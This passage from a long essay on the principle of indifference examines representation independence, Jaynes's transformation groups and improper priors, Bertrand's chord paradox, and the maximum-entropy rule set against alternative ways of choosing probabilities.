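A redescription, in their sense, replaces each proposition in one vocabulary with a proposition in another and preserves "and", "or" and "not". They call it faithful if it adds no new logical consequences. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" is faithful, but replacing two unrelated letters p and q with the same letter is not, because it excludes the case where p is true and q is false. A method is representation independent if it reaches corresponding conclusions before and after every faithful redescription.

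This is less demanding than robustness, the requirement that no harmless-looking addition make a difference, but it still excludes most useful methods. Suppose a method gives "colourful" the probability α when it has no information. "Colourful" could become "red" in a richer vocabulary, where everything is exactly one of red, blue, green and colourless, so red must have probability α. The same goes for blue and for green. But "colourful" could also become "red, blue or green", so

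α = α + α + α.

This leaves only α = 0, and exchanging "colourful" with "colourless" rules that out too. Halpern and Koller prove in general that if the premise contains only facts and no probabilities, a representation-independent method can establish at most that the probability of an undecided proposition lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Even a modest assumption of independence is incompatible with full invariance. Halpern and Koller prove that a representation-independent method, given no information about two letters p and q, cannot always conclude that the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Jeff Paris had already shown that no method that always selects a single distribution can be invariant under replacing a simple proposition with a compound one. In 1961 the philosopher Wesley Salmon made a similar invariance his criterion for inductive rules, but a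 commentator pointed out that Salmon's preferred rule violated it.

Van Horn's function must therefore depend on representation in this sense, as one of Halpern and Koller's examples shows. Suppose half of all birds fly. With the letters "bird" and "flies" and no other premise, there are four cases, two of them birds, one flying and one not. Counting gives "bird" a probability of 1/2. With the letters "bird" and "flying bird", we must add the premise that every flying bird is a bird, which leaves three cases. Half of the birds still fly, but "bird" now has a probability of 2/3, because only the first vocabulary distinguishes flying from flightless non-birds.

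### Vocabulary as information

Halpern and Koller think this dependence is partly justified. Whoever chooses a vocabulary decides which distinctions matter, and that choice can reflect their beliefs about the world. Someone who uses separate words for blue and green counters, but one word for all red ones, may expect the difference between blue and green to matter. On this view, 1/2 and 1/3 are answers to different questions, because the two vocabularies reflect different background beliefs.

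Halpern and Koller also give a good reason for caution about treating vocabulary as information. In their example, one robot has sensors for temperature and motion, and another has sensors for colour and distance. Each uses a vocabulary suited to its sensors, but both can describe the distance to a tree. Neither has observed anything yet. If vocabulary is information, the robots may assign different probabilities to the same distance, and they would have to swap these probabilities if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller do not find this reasonable.

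Halpern and Koller propose a compromise in which one decides beforehand which redescriptions should make no difference. One might allow "colourful" to become "red, blue or green" but not allow "red" to become "sparrow". One then starts with a set of probability distributions that the permitted redescriptions leave unchanged, and updates every distribution in the set as information arrives. Halpern and Koller prove that those redescriptions do not change the conclusions.

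Starting with equal weights, for example, protects against redescriptions that split every case into the same number of parts. This is why dividing red into crimson and scarlet cancelled the effect of dividing "not red" into blue and green. To protect against unequal splits, one can start with the set of all distributions in which separate subjects, such as colour and weather, are independent. Conclusions about independence then still hold if the colours are divided more finely. But the set includes distributions with every possible probability for red, so the method no longer gives red a single probability.

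The compromise makes the choice explicit without justifying it. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes a similar point about beliefs about who or where one is in a world. The philosopher David Builes had defended a principle of indifference for such beliefs partly because it specifies which possibilities to treat alike. The paper argues that specifying a partition is no advantage unless there is reason to think it is "uniquely rationally compelling". Van Horn's counting rule also specifies its cases, but its justification depends on his requirements, especially R2.

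*Against Self-Location* says that in ordinary cases one looks for a partition that matches the symmetries of the process that produces the outcome. For the cube factory, this would mean finding out how the machines work. If a worker sets the side length on a dial, without favouring any part of the dial, a uniform distribution over length is reasonable. If the worker pours a random amount of molten iron into an adjustable mould, a uniform distribution over volume is better.

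But the original problem was what to believe without knowing any of this. As Norton asks, if some fact makes one description the right one, do the paradoxes not return for anyone who is ignorant of that fact? One could divide belief equally among length, area and volume, which gives a side of at most 1/2 a probability of

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8)/3 = 7/24.

This applies indifference to three quantities that the machines might control. Someone else might add a fourth, the total length of a cube's twelve edges, which is proportional to the side. The probability then rises to 11/32.

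## Continuous quantities and Bertrand's chords

The side of a cube can have infinitely many lengths, so there is no finite list of cases to permute. Jaynes still compared two problems about which the reasoner has the same information, but he turned one into the other by changing coordinates instead of permuting cases, for example by measuring from another starting point or in other units.

Such changes form a group if each can be undone by another of them and making any two in a row has the same effect as making one of them. Jaynes therefore named his method "transformation groups". He described it as indifference between problems rather than events. He distrusted intuitions about which events are equally possible, but thought the statement of a problem determines which other problems are equivalent to it.

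### Location and scale

Suppose a surveyor wants to find where a buried pipe crosses a long road. Let μ be the pipe's distance from a milestone, counted as negative in one direction. The surveyor's instrument has errors of the same size wherever the pipe is, so μ is a location parameter. The surveyor's prior has density f, so a short interval of length dμ around μ has probability f(μ) dμ.

A second surveyor measures from a point b metres further back and so records μ + b. If g is this surveyor's density, the two describe the same pipe consistently only if

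f(μ) = g(μ + b).

This is a transformation equation, and it holds whatever they know. If they know nothing that distinguishes one stretch of road from another, they are also in the same state of knowledge, so f and g are the same function. Then f(μ) = f(μ + b) for every b, so the density must be constant.

Units of measurement lead to a different result. In an example from Jaynes, two observers time random events with watches that run at different rates. Let s be the average wait between events on the first watch, and let the second watch advance by a seconds for each second on the first. The second observer records the average wait as as, and an interval of length ds becomes one of length a ds. Consistency requires

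f(s) = a g(as).

If neither observer knows anything about the time scale of the process, then g = f. Setting s = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density has the form

f(s) = c/s

for some constant c. A quantity like s, which changes only by a factor when the units change, is a scale parameter. This density gives the rule of equal probabilities for equal ratios that van Fraassen considered for the cubes.

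The physicist Harold Jeffreys had already proposed the density 1/s for positive quantities because it keeps its form if one replaces s by a power of s. Jaynes replies that being positive is not enough to justify this density. For example, if μ is a location parameter and t is the positive number for which μ = t − 1/t, a constant density for μ implies a density for t proportional to 1 + 1/t² rather than 1/t. The justification for 1/s is that the choice of units makes no difference, and one has to establish this separately for each quantity.

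### Infinite totals

Neither the constant density nor c/s can have a total probability of 1, so statisticians call both priors improper. A constant density gives every metre of an endless road the same probability, so the total is infinite if that probability is positive and zero if it is zero. The density c/s has the same problem because it gives the same probability to every doubling of s, and there are infinitely many doublings above and below any value.

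An improper prior can still lead to an ordinary probability distribution once there are data. If the surveyor's instrument reads 40 metres and has a typical error of 2 metres, a constant prior over the endless road yields a distribution centred on 40 metres with a spread of 2 metres. Parts of the road far from 40 metres hardly affect this result.

Jaynes treats complete ignorance as an idealization, because an earthly problem never stays equivalent when we move it from St Louis to the Andromeda nebula or rescale it from the size of an atom to that of a galaxy. In practice we can always restrict the range of possible values, and he holds that the density must keep its form within that range.

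This is sensible advice, but the original argument no longer proves it. Suppose both observers know that the average wait is between 1 and 1,000 seconds on the first watch. If the second watch runs twice as fast, its owner knows that the wait is between 2 and 2,000 seconds. Because their limits differ, the observers are not in equivalent states of knowledge, and the argument no longer requires them to assign equal densities. One can still argue that the limits are remote and rough enough to ignore, but this is a judgment about the particular problem.

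### An unknown probability of success

Jaynes also looked for a prior for the probability θ that a trial succeeds. Laplace's prior is uniform from 0 to 1, like the one behind Carnap's c*, so it makes a second success only 2/3 probable after a first. Jaynes objects that if one small sample from an unlabelled jar in a laboratory dissolves in water, a chemist concludes at once that all of the compound is soluble.

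In his derivation, Jaynes imagines a large population whose members have read conflicting newspapers and so assign different probabilities θ to success. They all receive the same evidence. By the product rule, this evidence multiplies each person's odds θ/(1 − θ) by a factor a, the ratio of its probability if the trial succeeds to its probability if the trial fails. If a = 3, odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 1.

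Jaynes defines a state of "total confusion" as one in which the population as a whole learns nothing. Individuals change their minds, but the number of people in any given range of opinion remains the same. The odds therefore behave like a scale parameter, and their density must be proportional to 1/odds. In terms of θ, this becomes

f(θ) = c/[θ(1 − θ)].

This density is also improper, because its integral diverges at both 0 and 1. After r successes in n trials, with at least one success and one failure, the probability that the next trial succeeds is r/n. If every trial has succeeded, the density is still improper, but its weight is overwhelmingly near θ = 1, as the chemist's inference requires.

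After one success and one failure, Jaynes's prior becomes Laplace's uniform distribution. Jaynes concludes that Laplace's prior suits someone who knows that both results are physically possible, while his own describes an earlier stage, when even this is unknown. For example, someone picking apples from a crate may well know that it could contain both colours, whereas a chemist expects samples of one compound to behave alike.

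The imagined population is harder to accept. Jaynes merges its members into the mind of a single statistician, but a range of opinions in a crowd is not the same as one person's ignorance. A different story might lead to other transformations and therefore another prior.

Jaeger (2003), in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*, tries to remove this dependence on a story. He asks which transformations of the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes are natural. He requires a transformation to keep zero probabilities at zero and positive probabilities positive. It must also preserve mixtures. If one distribution is a mixture of two others, as a week's traffic is a mixture of weekday and weekend traffic, the transformed distribution must be a mixture of the other two after they are transformed.

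For three or more outcomes, Jaeger proves that the only transformations that qualify are those that multiply each probability by its own positive constant and then rescale the results to sum to 1. His example is a survey of buses, cars and bicycles in which some assistants count vehicles and others count people. Suppose an average bus carries 10 people, a car 1.5 and a bicycle 1.01. If the vehicles are 10 per cent buses, 60 per cent cars and 30 per cent bicycles, the shares of people are about 45, 41 and 14 per cent.

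Jaeger then proves that one prior alone is invariant under all these transformations. Its density is proportional to 1 divided by the product of all the probabilities, a formula that J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1932. For two outcomes it is Jaynes's prior. The choice makes the most difference when there are few data:

| Prior density for θ | Next success after 1 success in 1 trial | Next success after 3 successes in 4 trials |
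|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Proportional to 1/√[θ(1 − θ)] (Jeffreys) | 3/4 | 7/10 |
| Proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)] (Haldane, Jaynes) | 1, as a limit | 3/4 |

Jaeger considers his theorem a more robust justification than Jaynes's because anyone who derives a different prior from invariance must use transformations that violate one of his two conditions. The first theorem fails when there are only two outcomes, because every continuous, increasing function from the interval [0, 1] to itself that fixes 0 and 1 then meets both conditions. The conditions therefore cannot single out Jaynes's prior for success and failure.

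The traffic survey also shows how extreme this kind of ignorance is. Jaeger's project leader must have the same expectations whether an assistant counted vehicles or people. But buses carry the most people, so whenever there is other traffic, their share is larger in a count of people than in a count of vehicles. With any prior that sums to 1, the leader would therefore expect a larger share of buses from the assistants who counted people. Only an improper prior allows the same expectations for both counts, and a leader who knows buses are large has no reason to want them to be the same.

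### Two instruments

In 1979 the philosopher of statistics Teddy Seidenfeld objected that choosing priors by invariance can conflict with conditioning, the rule for updating probabilities on new data. They can conflict because the invariance depends on how the data relate to the unknown quantity, so different measurements can lead to different priors.

For example, one technician measures the edge of a metal cube with a ruler whose errors do not depend on the length. The edge is therefore a location parameter, and its prior should be uniform. Another technician measures the cube's volume by water displacement, with errors that do not depend on the volume, so the prior over volumes should be uniform. The technicians then exchange readings.

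Both technicians now have the same two readings, and by the product rule the order in which they received them should not matter. But volume increases four times as fast with the edge at 2 centimetres as at 1 centimetre. The second technician's prior therefore gives a short range of edges near 2 centimetres four times as much weight as an equal range near 1 centimetre, while the first technician's gives them equal weight. Their final odds between these ranges still differ by a factor of four.

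Jaynes could answer that each technician should have started with one prior that took account of everything they knew, including both instruments. They would then agree, but they still wouldn't know which prior to use, since no density is uniform over both edges and volumes. If the units were irrelevant, the density 1/s would suit both quantities. But the units matter here, because the technicians know the size of their instruments' errors in centimetres and cubic centimetres.

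### Three answers about a chord

A geometrical problem became the best-known test of Jaynes's method. In 1889 Bertrand asked about a chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, that someone draws at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? (He actually asked about a shorter chord, but later writers turned the question round.)

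Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and chords get longer as they approach the centre. The question is therefore whether the chord passes within half a radius of the centre. Three ways of spreading probability evenly give three answers:

| What is uniform | When the chord is longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chord's direction from a fixed end point | It falls within the triangle's 60° angle at that point, out of 180° | 1/3 |
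| The chord's distance from the centre | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| The position of the midpoint within the circle | The midpoint lies in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, so none of the three answers was either correct or false. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, collected the opinions of ten authors and found that only Émile Borel definitely preferred one answer, 1/2, though he gave no proof.

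### Jaynes's solution

Jaynes restates the problem as tossing a long straw onto a circle on the floor. Given that the straw crosses the circle, it marks out a chord. The wording does not specify which way an observer is facing, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes argues that if the problem has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on these things. It also cannot depend on obviously irrelevant details, such as the circle's colour.

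The midpoint of a chord determines the chord, unless the midpoint is the centre of the circle. Jaynes therefore looks for a density f(r, φ) of midpoints per unit of area, where r is the midpoint's distance from the centre and φ is its direction. Two observers who face different ways have the same information, so f cannot depend on φ.

Next comes the size of the circle, whose radius we can call R. Let G(t) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance tR of the centre. Now draw a smaller circle with the same centre and radius aR. A straw that crosses the smaller circle has the same midpoint in both, so the probability that it crosses the smaller one is G(a). Given that it does, its midpoint lies within a fraction t of the smaller radius with probability G(ta)/G(a). If size makes no difference, this must equal G(t), and so

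G(ta) = G(t)G(a).

The solutions are the powers G(t) = t^q, with q > 0. A random chord is longer than the triangle's side with probability G(1/2), which is 1/2 if q = 1 and 1/4 if q = 2. Both answers are therefore consistent with invariance under changes of scale.

The answer 1/3 does not hold for circles of every size. Suppose the directions are uniform for one circle. Of the straws that cross a concentric circle of half the radius, about 48 per cent mark out a chord longer than the side of the smaller circle's inscribed equilateral triangle, instead of 33 per cent.

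Finally, move the circle a distance b without moving the straws. A straw whose distance from the old centre was r is now at a distance |r − b cos φ| from the new one. The distribution must be the same for both circles. For straws that are parallel to one another, sliding the circle across them can make no difference only if they are evenly spread. The distance from the centre is then uniform, so q = 1 and

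f(r, φ) = 1/(2πRr).

This density becomes infinite at the centre. Equal steps in distance from the centre have equal probabilities, but the rings they cover get smaller towards the middle, so the midpoints are more crowded there. The probability of a chord longer than the triangle's side is 1/2. Jaynes says that invariance under moving the circle is enough to determine this answer, and that invariance under changing its size serves as a check. If the two requirements had conflicted, the problem would have had no solution.

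Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tested the prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle until 128 had landed on it. The chord lengths closely matched what he had predicted. Jaynes explains that any other distribution would differ between circles in slightly different places. Someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such differences, although a precise machine could produce any distribution on a given circle.

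The straws have to be long because a finite straw can end inside the circle, and we must then decide how to treat that toss. If we discard such tosses, we lose a larger share of the long chords than of the short ones, because a straw is less likely to span a long chord. For a straw twice as long as the diameter, the probability that the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle falls to about 0.43. *Bertrand's paradox, principle of indifference and frequencies* removes this dependence on length by letting the straw grow without limit, which brings the probability back to 1/2.

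### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that rotation, scale and translation invariance do not single out the answer 1/2, because each can mean different things. For example, the meaning of moving the circle depends on how one selects the chord.

Suppose we throw darts that each carry a straw, and turn each straw until its dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If we move the circle slightly, the dart still marks the midpoint, but we have to turn the straw to a new angle. Jaynes's straws instead stayed on the same line while the midpoint changed. Translation invariance for the darts therefore requires the midpoints to be uniform over the circle's area, which gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

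You get the answer 1/3 if you choose the chord with a spinner. You start at the centre, spin a needle and walk the way it points until you reach the circumference. There you spin again and draw the chord along the needle. The problem doesn't specify which way you face before either spin, so both angles must be uniformly distributed. Changing the circle's size or position does not affect the angles. Jaynes excluded this answer by comparing two circles with the same centre, but the spinner procedure gives us no reason to make that comparison.

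Some writers think tossing straws is the only natural way to select a whole chord, since darts and spinners select only points or angles. To answer this objection, Drory stood a pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts. Of these chords, 123 (34 per cent) were longer than the side of the triangle, which is close to the predicted third and far from a half.

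The experiments test different procedures, so they do not contradict each other. Jaynes's derivation is correct for lines that fall without regard to the circle, but Bertrand did not say that the chord came from such a line. By Jaynes's own standard, a problem statement should include every circumstance that, by common sense, may affect the result. The method of selecting the chord clearly affects it, so Bertrand's wording is incomplete.

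Jaynes would still look for an answer because, as a matter of courtesy, he would presume that a problem has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise. This presumption is a good way to begin an investigation, but it cannot show that the missing procedure was straw-tossing. Drory thinks the real use of transformation groups is in problems where we already know the procedure, because they can then yield the distribution even when it is unclear which quantity to treat as uniform.

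### Indifference between procedures

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel distinguishes two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to split Bertrand's question into several questions with different answers, and the other is to show that it has a single answer.

Louis Marinoff took the first way in 1994, matching each answer to its own random procedure. Shackel objects that Bertrand asked about random choice in general, and repeats van Fraassen's point that the principle of indifference was not supposed to need such extra information. This criticism seems right for the principle in its old, unrestricted form, but it has less force against someone who claims only that definite information sometimes contains a symmetry.

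Jaynes took the second way. Shackel replies that Jaynes solved a narrower problem, because his argument links the chord that an infinite line makes in one circle with the chord that the same line makes in another. Bertrand's question concerns any circle, but it does not involve lines that connect the chords of different circles.

Being indifferent between the procedures themselves doesn't resolve the paradox because, as with the cubes, the average depends on which ones we include. It is 13/36 for the three classical answers, and 17/48 if we count the spinner and the falling stick separately. Shackel argues more generally that there are infinitely many probability distributions over chords and no natural way to spread probability evenly over them, so the paradox returns when we try to be indifferent between distributions.

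He also tries to eliminate the answer 1/4, arguing that all diameters share a midpoint and so have a total probability of zero. This is a weak reason to single out that answer, because choosing either the distance from the centre or the direction uniformly also gives diameters a probability of zero. Drory avoids the issue by excluding diameters from the start, which leaves all three answers unchanged.

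Attempts to solve the paradox continue. Shackel's *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024) examines archived remarks by the philosopher Franz Brentano, who said he had a solution but never published it. The remarks contain an incomplete justification and no worked demonstration.

### When relabelling changes the measure

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the problem as a failure of what they call labelling invariance. They represent indifference by the Haar measure, which stays the same under a given group of movements. On a circle, for example, the group is the rotations, and the measure of an arc is proportional to its length.

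A labelling matches the points of one such space one to one with those of another. Labelling invariance would require matched sets of points to have equal probabilities. This always holds with finitely many points, because a one-to-one matching preserves the number of points in a set. This is why Van Horn's changes of variables never alter a ratio of counts.

With infinitely many points, a one-to-one matching can fail to preserve the uniform distribution. For example, if positions on two circles are numbered from 0 up to 1, we can match each point x on the first with the point x² on the second. Every point on each circle then has exactly one partner, but the half of the first circle from 0 to 1/2 is matched with only a quarter of the second, from 0 to 1/4. The matching therefore does not carry the uniform distribution on the first circle to the uniform distribution on the second.

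Gyenis and Rédei conclude from the paradox only that labelling invariance fails, which they say does not refute the principle of indifference. In their view, different uniform distributions belong to different models of a phenomenon, so nobody has to assign two probabilities to the same event in one model, and the contradiction disappears. But someone who knows only Bertrand's wording still cannot tell from this which model to use. The failure of labelling invariance is serious for Jaynes's programme, because he wanted a description of the information to determine the probabilities, and here two equally complete descriptions lead to different probabilities.

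### Rotations as renamings

Swanson's rule about permuting symbols also has to cover a point on a circle, a point on a rod and a random chord. A name stands for the unknown point. Rotating a circle becomes a permutation of symbols once we name the rotated points.

Let c be an unknown point on a circle, d the point a third of the way round from c, and e the point a third of the way round from d. Another third brings us back to c, so the names form a cycle, as they did for the number with three values. c is therefore equally likely to lie in each third of the circle. With names for n equally spaced points, the same argument gives each arc covering 1/n of the circle a probability of 1/n. Letting n grow without limit gives the uniform distribution.

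A rod has ends, so we cannot rotate it. But we can define d as the point a third of the rod further along, starting again from the left whenever we pass the right end. The three names again form a cycle, and each third of the rod gets a probability of 1/3. We could instead have defined d by adding a third to the square of the position. The names would still form a cycle, but equal ranges of the square would be equally probable. If we repeat each construction with n names, for every n, the point lies in the left half with probability 1/2 under the first set of definitions and 1/4 under the second.

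The chord has the same difficulty. If we name its two end points and define rotated copies of each separately, both are uniformly distributed on the circumference and the answer is 1/3. If we name its distance from the centre and shift that as we did the position on the rod, the answer is 1/2. Permuting symbols makes the argument rigorous, but the transformations have to come from the definitions.

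### Starting from finite sets

In his book, Jaynes's policy is to do every calculation on a finite set first and take a limit only at the end. He blames many paradoxes about infinity on writers who begin with an infinite set and do not specify how they reached it. In the 1968 paper, he applies this idea to continuous quantities by starting with separate points and letting their number grow. If there is no other information, the probability of a range of values is then proportional to the number of points it contains.

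Twelve equally spaced points on the circumference determine 66 chords, of which 18 are longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. If we know only that someone will draw one of these chords, invariance under renaming makes them equally probable, so the probability of a longer chord is 18/66, or about 0.27. With 1,200 points it is about 0.333, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of points increases. If we instead use the points of a square grid inside the circle as the chords' midpoints, the probability approaches 1/4 as the grid becomes finer. The policy rules out contradictions within a calculation because each sequence of finite sets has its own limit, but someone still has to choose the sequence.

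Probabilities can also depend on how a finite range is extended to an infinite one. Suppose a scale parameter s has a density proportional to 1/s between 1/L and L. The probability that s is less than 1 is 1/2 for every L greater than 1, and therefore also in the limit as L grows. If the range instead runs from 1/L to L², it contains twice as many doublings above 1 as below, and the probability is 1/3. Both ranges eventually include every positive number. The two limits often agree after informative data, but before any data the improper prior does not determine which is right.

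Van Horn partly extends his theorem to infinite domains by keeping each premise finite and obtaining probabilities for the infinite case as limits. For example, if a propositional letter represents each binary digit of a quantity between 0 and 1, and we have no information about any of the digits, then the first k digits have 2^k equally probable combinations. Each combination corresponds to an interval of length 1/2^k. Adding more digits leaves these probabilities unchanged.

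No finite formula can express that the quantity is at most 1/3, because the binary expansion of 1/3 never ends. But finite formulas can express that it is at most 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on, with probabilities that approach 1/3 from below, or at most 1/2, 3/8, 11/32 and so on, with probabilities that approach 1/3 from above. The probability that the quantity is at most 1/3 must therefore be 1/3.

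The extension is partial because one of Van Horn's requirements, R4, fails in the limit. R4 requires every case that the premise allows to be more probable than a contradiction. As the number of digits grows, the probability of any exact value falls to zero, although the quantity must have some value.

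## Maximum entropy and the renaming requirement

When the information treats cases unequally, renaming equates the probabilities of fewer of them. It made five faces of the loaded die equally probable but left the probability of six open. In 1957 Jaynes proposed filling such gaps with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the information. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives the rationale that someone who adopts this distribution commits least on whatever the evidence leaves open.

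The rule needs information in the form of a condition on probabilities. Jaynes calls information testable if a procedure can determine, for any proposed distribution, whether it agrees with the information. "The expected number of spots is 4.5" is testable. "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100" is not, even if we respect Jones's opinion. Testable information defines a set of allowed distributions, and Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic I*, represents a doctor's background knowledge as such a set.

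### A die with mean 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the rule with a die, in what van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*, calls by the name in his title. A fair die averages 3.5 spots, but this one has averaged 4.5 over a very long series of throws. If we adopt 4.5 as the expected number of spots on a throw, the six probabilities must satisfy

p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ + 6p₆ = 4.5.

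Many distributions do. One gives four and five a probability of 1/2 each, and another gives 0.3 to one and 0.7 to six.

The entropy of a distribution over n cases is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where a case with probability 0 contributes nothing. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if one case is certain and log n if all n are equally probable, which for a die is about 1.79. The two distributions just mentioned have entropies of 0.69 and 0.61.

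To find the greatest entropy that the mean allows, take a tiny amount of probability ε from each of the faces one and three, and give both amounts to two. The mean stays the same, and the entropy changes by about

ε(log p₁ + log p₃ − 2 log p₂).

At the maximum, neither this shift nor its reverse can increase the entropy, so the bracket must be zero and p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same holds for any three neighbouring faces. Each probability is therefore a fixed multiple of the one before, and a mean of 4.5 requires a multiple of about 1.449. The probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six, and their entropy is 1.61.

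### What renaming still requires

Only the identity renaming of the faces preserves the constraint on the mean. Swapping one and six, for example, would change the constraint to 6p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ + p₆ = 4.5, which allows a different set of distributions. The renaming requirement therefore does not make any two faces of this die equally probable.

The renaming requirement still connects this die with others. If we number the faces in reverse, a mean of 4.5 becomes a mean of 2.5, so the probabilities for a mean of 2.5 must be the same six numbers in reverse order. The entropy rule satisfies this requirement because H is a sum, and the order of its terms makes no difference.

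If a renaming preserves the constraints, maximizing entropy gives equal probabilities to the cases the renaming exchanges. If it did not, renaming the chosen distribution would yield a different one that was also allowed and had the same entropy. But the average of two different distributions with equal entropy has greater entropy than either, and constraints on expected values allow the average if they allow both. So the chosen distribution would not have had the greatest entropy. Without any constraints, every permutation of the n cases is an allowed renaming, so each case gets probability 1/n.

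*What You See Is What You Get* (Paris 2014) gives an example with two letters and a single constraint, that both are true with probability 1/3. The maximum entropy rule gives the other three truth assignments probability 2/9 each. Swapping the letters would only make the two assignments with exactly one true letter equally probable. To give the same probability to the assignment where both letters are false, Paris uses any rearrangement of sentences that preserves their logical relations. His symmetry therefore corresponds to Van Horn's change of variables and goes beyond Clayton and Waddington's renaming. He thinks this version of indifference is beyond criticism, but stresses that many rules besides maximum entropy satisfy it.

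Two such rules are easy to describe. One chooses the allowed distribution closest to equal probabilities, as measured by the sum of the squared differences. The other takes the average of all the allowed distributions, weighting them evenly. Both treat labels alike, yet they disagree with the entropy rule about the die with mean 4.5:

| Face | Greatest entropy | Least squares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
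| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.261 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 | 0.342 |

### Paris and Vencovská's conditions

Choosing among these columns requires further principles. Shore and Johnson derived the entropy rule from axioms in 1980, but they assumed that the right rule maximizes some function and asked only which one. Paris and Vencovská assumed only that the agent chooses some distribution that satisfies the constraints. They set out to collect common-sense requirements on this choice and found, to their surprise, that only maximum entropy met them all.

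One condition in their 1990 theorem is a renaming principle for complete descriptions: if two sets of constraints differ only in which truth assignment is which, so do the resulting probabilities. There are seven others:

- Equivalence: constraints that allow the same distributions lead to the same choice.
- Irrelevant information: constraints on other letters make no difference.
- Open-mindedness: a case gets probability 0 only if the constraints force this.
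- Continuity: a small change in the allowed distributions changes the probabilities only slightly.
- Obstinacy: adding a constraint that the chosen probabilities already satisfy changes nothing.
- Relativization: if the probability of rain is fixed, constraints on what happens when it is dry do not affect the probabilities given rain.
- Independence: if the constraints fix only the probability of a, and those of b and c given a, then b and c are independent given a.

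Renaming supplies the starting point, which is that cases are equally probable until a constraint separates them. The rest of the theorem would survive with another starting point. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, uses a more general rule that begins with a prior distribution q and chooses the allowed distribution p with the greatest relative entropy,

−(p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)).

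If q is uniform, this is Jaynes's rule. If q instead makes each letter true with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the resulting rule still meets the other seven conditions and treats every letter alike. But it assigns probability 0.2 to a letter about which nothing is known. Only a renaming principle that can exchange whole truth assignments excludes this rule, so Clayton and Waddington's requirement is not enough.

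The other conditions determine how far a constraint moves the probabilities away from equality. Least squares fails the open-mindedness condition because, if the mean of the die is 5, it gives one and two a probability of 0, though the constraint allows both. Averaging fails the obstinacy and irrelevant information conditions. The independence condition excludes the rule that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. If we know only that b and c each have probability 0.2, that rule gives "b and c" a probability of 0.071, whereas independence and the entropy rule require 0.04.

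I would expect a sceptic to resist the independence condition, since it treats not knowing about a connection as if there were none. A person who knows how common red hair and freckles are, but not whether they go together, would have to treat them as unrelated. That may be the best single guess, because the correlation could be positive or negative, but it is a substantive choice that no relabelling of cases justifies.

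### Averaging over the allowed distributions

Averaging also has defenders. The philosopher George Masterton proposed maximizing the entropy of a distribution over the allowed probability functions, then adopting the expected probabilities. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) proves that this is equivalent to averaging, because the maximum-entropy distribution spreads its weight evenly.

The two rules give different probabilities for a coin when we know only that heads is at least as probable as tails. The entropy rule gives heads 1/2, the lowest value allowed, and averaging gives 3/4. Paris defends 1/2 with the obstinacy condition. Someone who knew nothing about the coin would already give heads and tails 1/2 each, and so would already believe that heads was at least as probable as tails. Adding this belief as a constraint should not change the probabilities. He adds that 3/4 seems attractive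 only if we are estimating an objective chance, whereas the entropy rule is about degrees of belief.

This is convincing if the constraint only records what the person already believed. But the constraint would look the same if a reliable informant had examined the coin and reported that it does not favour tails. That report would rule out half the possible biases, and most people would then expect heads to be somewhat more probable than tails.

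Averaging violates language invariance, the requirement that adding letters to the language should not change the existing probabilities. With a single letter for heads, averaging gives heads probability 3/4. If we add an unconstrained letter for tomorrow's weather, there are four truth assignments to spread probability over, and the average for heads falls to 11/16. With ten letters it is about 0.51. The entropy rule gives 1/2 in every case.

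*Invariant Equivocation* describes an enlargement with the opposite effect. Suppose we add statements about the coin's chance of heads, and require belief in heads to equal its expected chance. Maximizing entropy over the chances from 1/2 to 1 spreads belief evenly across them, so the entropy rule now gives heads 3/4 instead of 1/2, while averaging gives 3/4 with or without these statements. The paper judges the two rules even on this comparison, and recommends averaging for most scientific estimates of chances.

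The paper's best example for this recommendation is a coin from one of 52 machines. One machine makes coins whose chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52. For another machine the range is 0.54 to 0.72, and for the other fifty it is 0.68 to 0.84. Since 1/2 is an allowed value, the entropy rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, although the coin almost certainly came from a machine that never makes fair coins. The paper instead gives each machine the same probability and averages within its range, which gives heads about 0.75. But most of the improvement comes from including the machines, since treating them as equally probable and then applying the entropy rule within each range already gives 0.67.

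Under both rules, dividing the cases differently can change the probabilities. Seidenfeld described fourteen views of a fallen die, which record the top number and how it compares with the sum of two visible side faces. Only one view has a one on top, so giving the views equal probability gives a one a probability of 1/14. Paris replies that a list of the fourteen views omits what we know about the symmetry of the die. His reply, like Van Horn's theory, requires the premise to include such knowledge.

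### The conflict with conditioning

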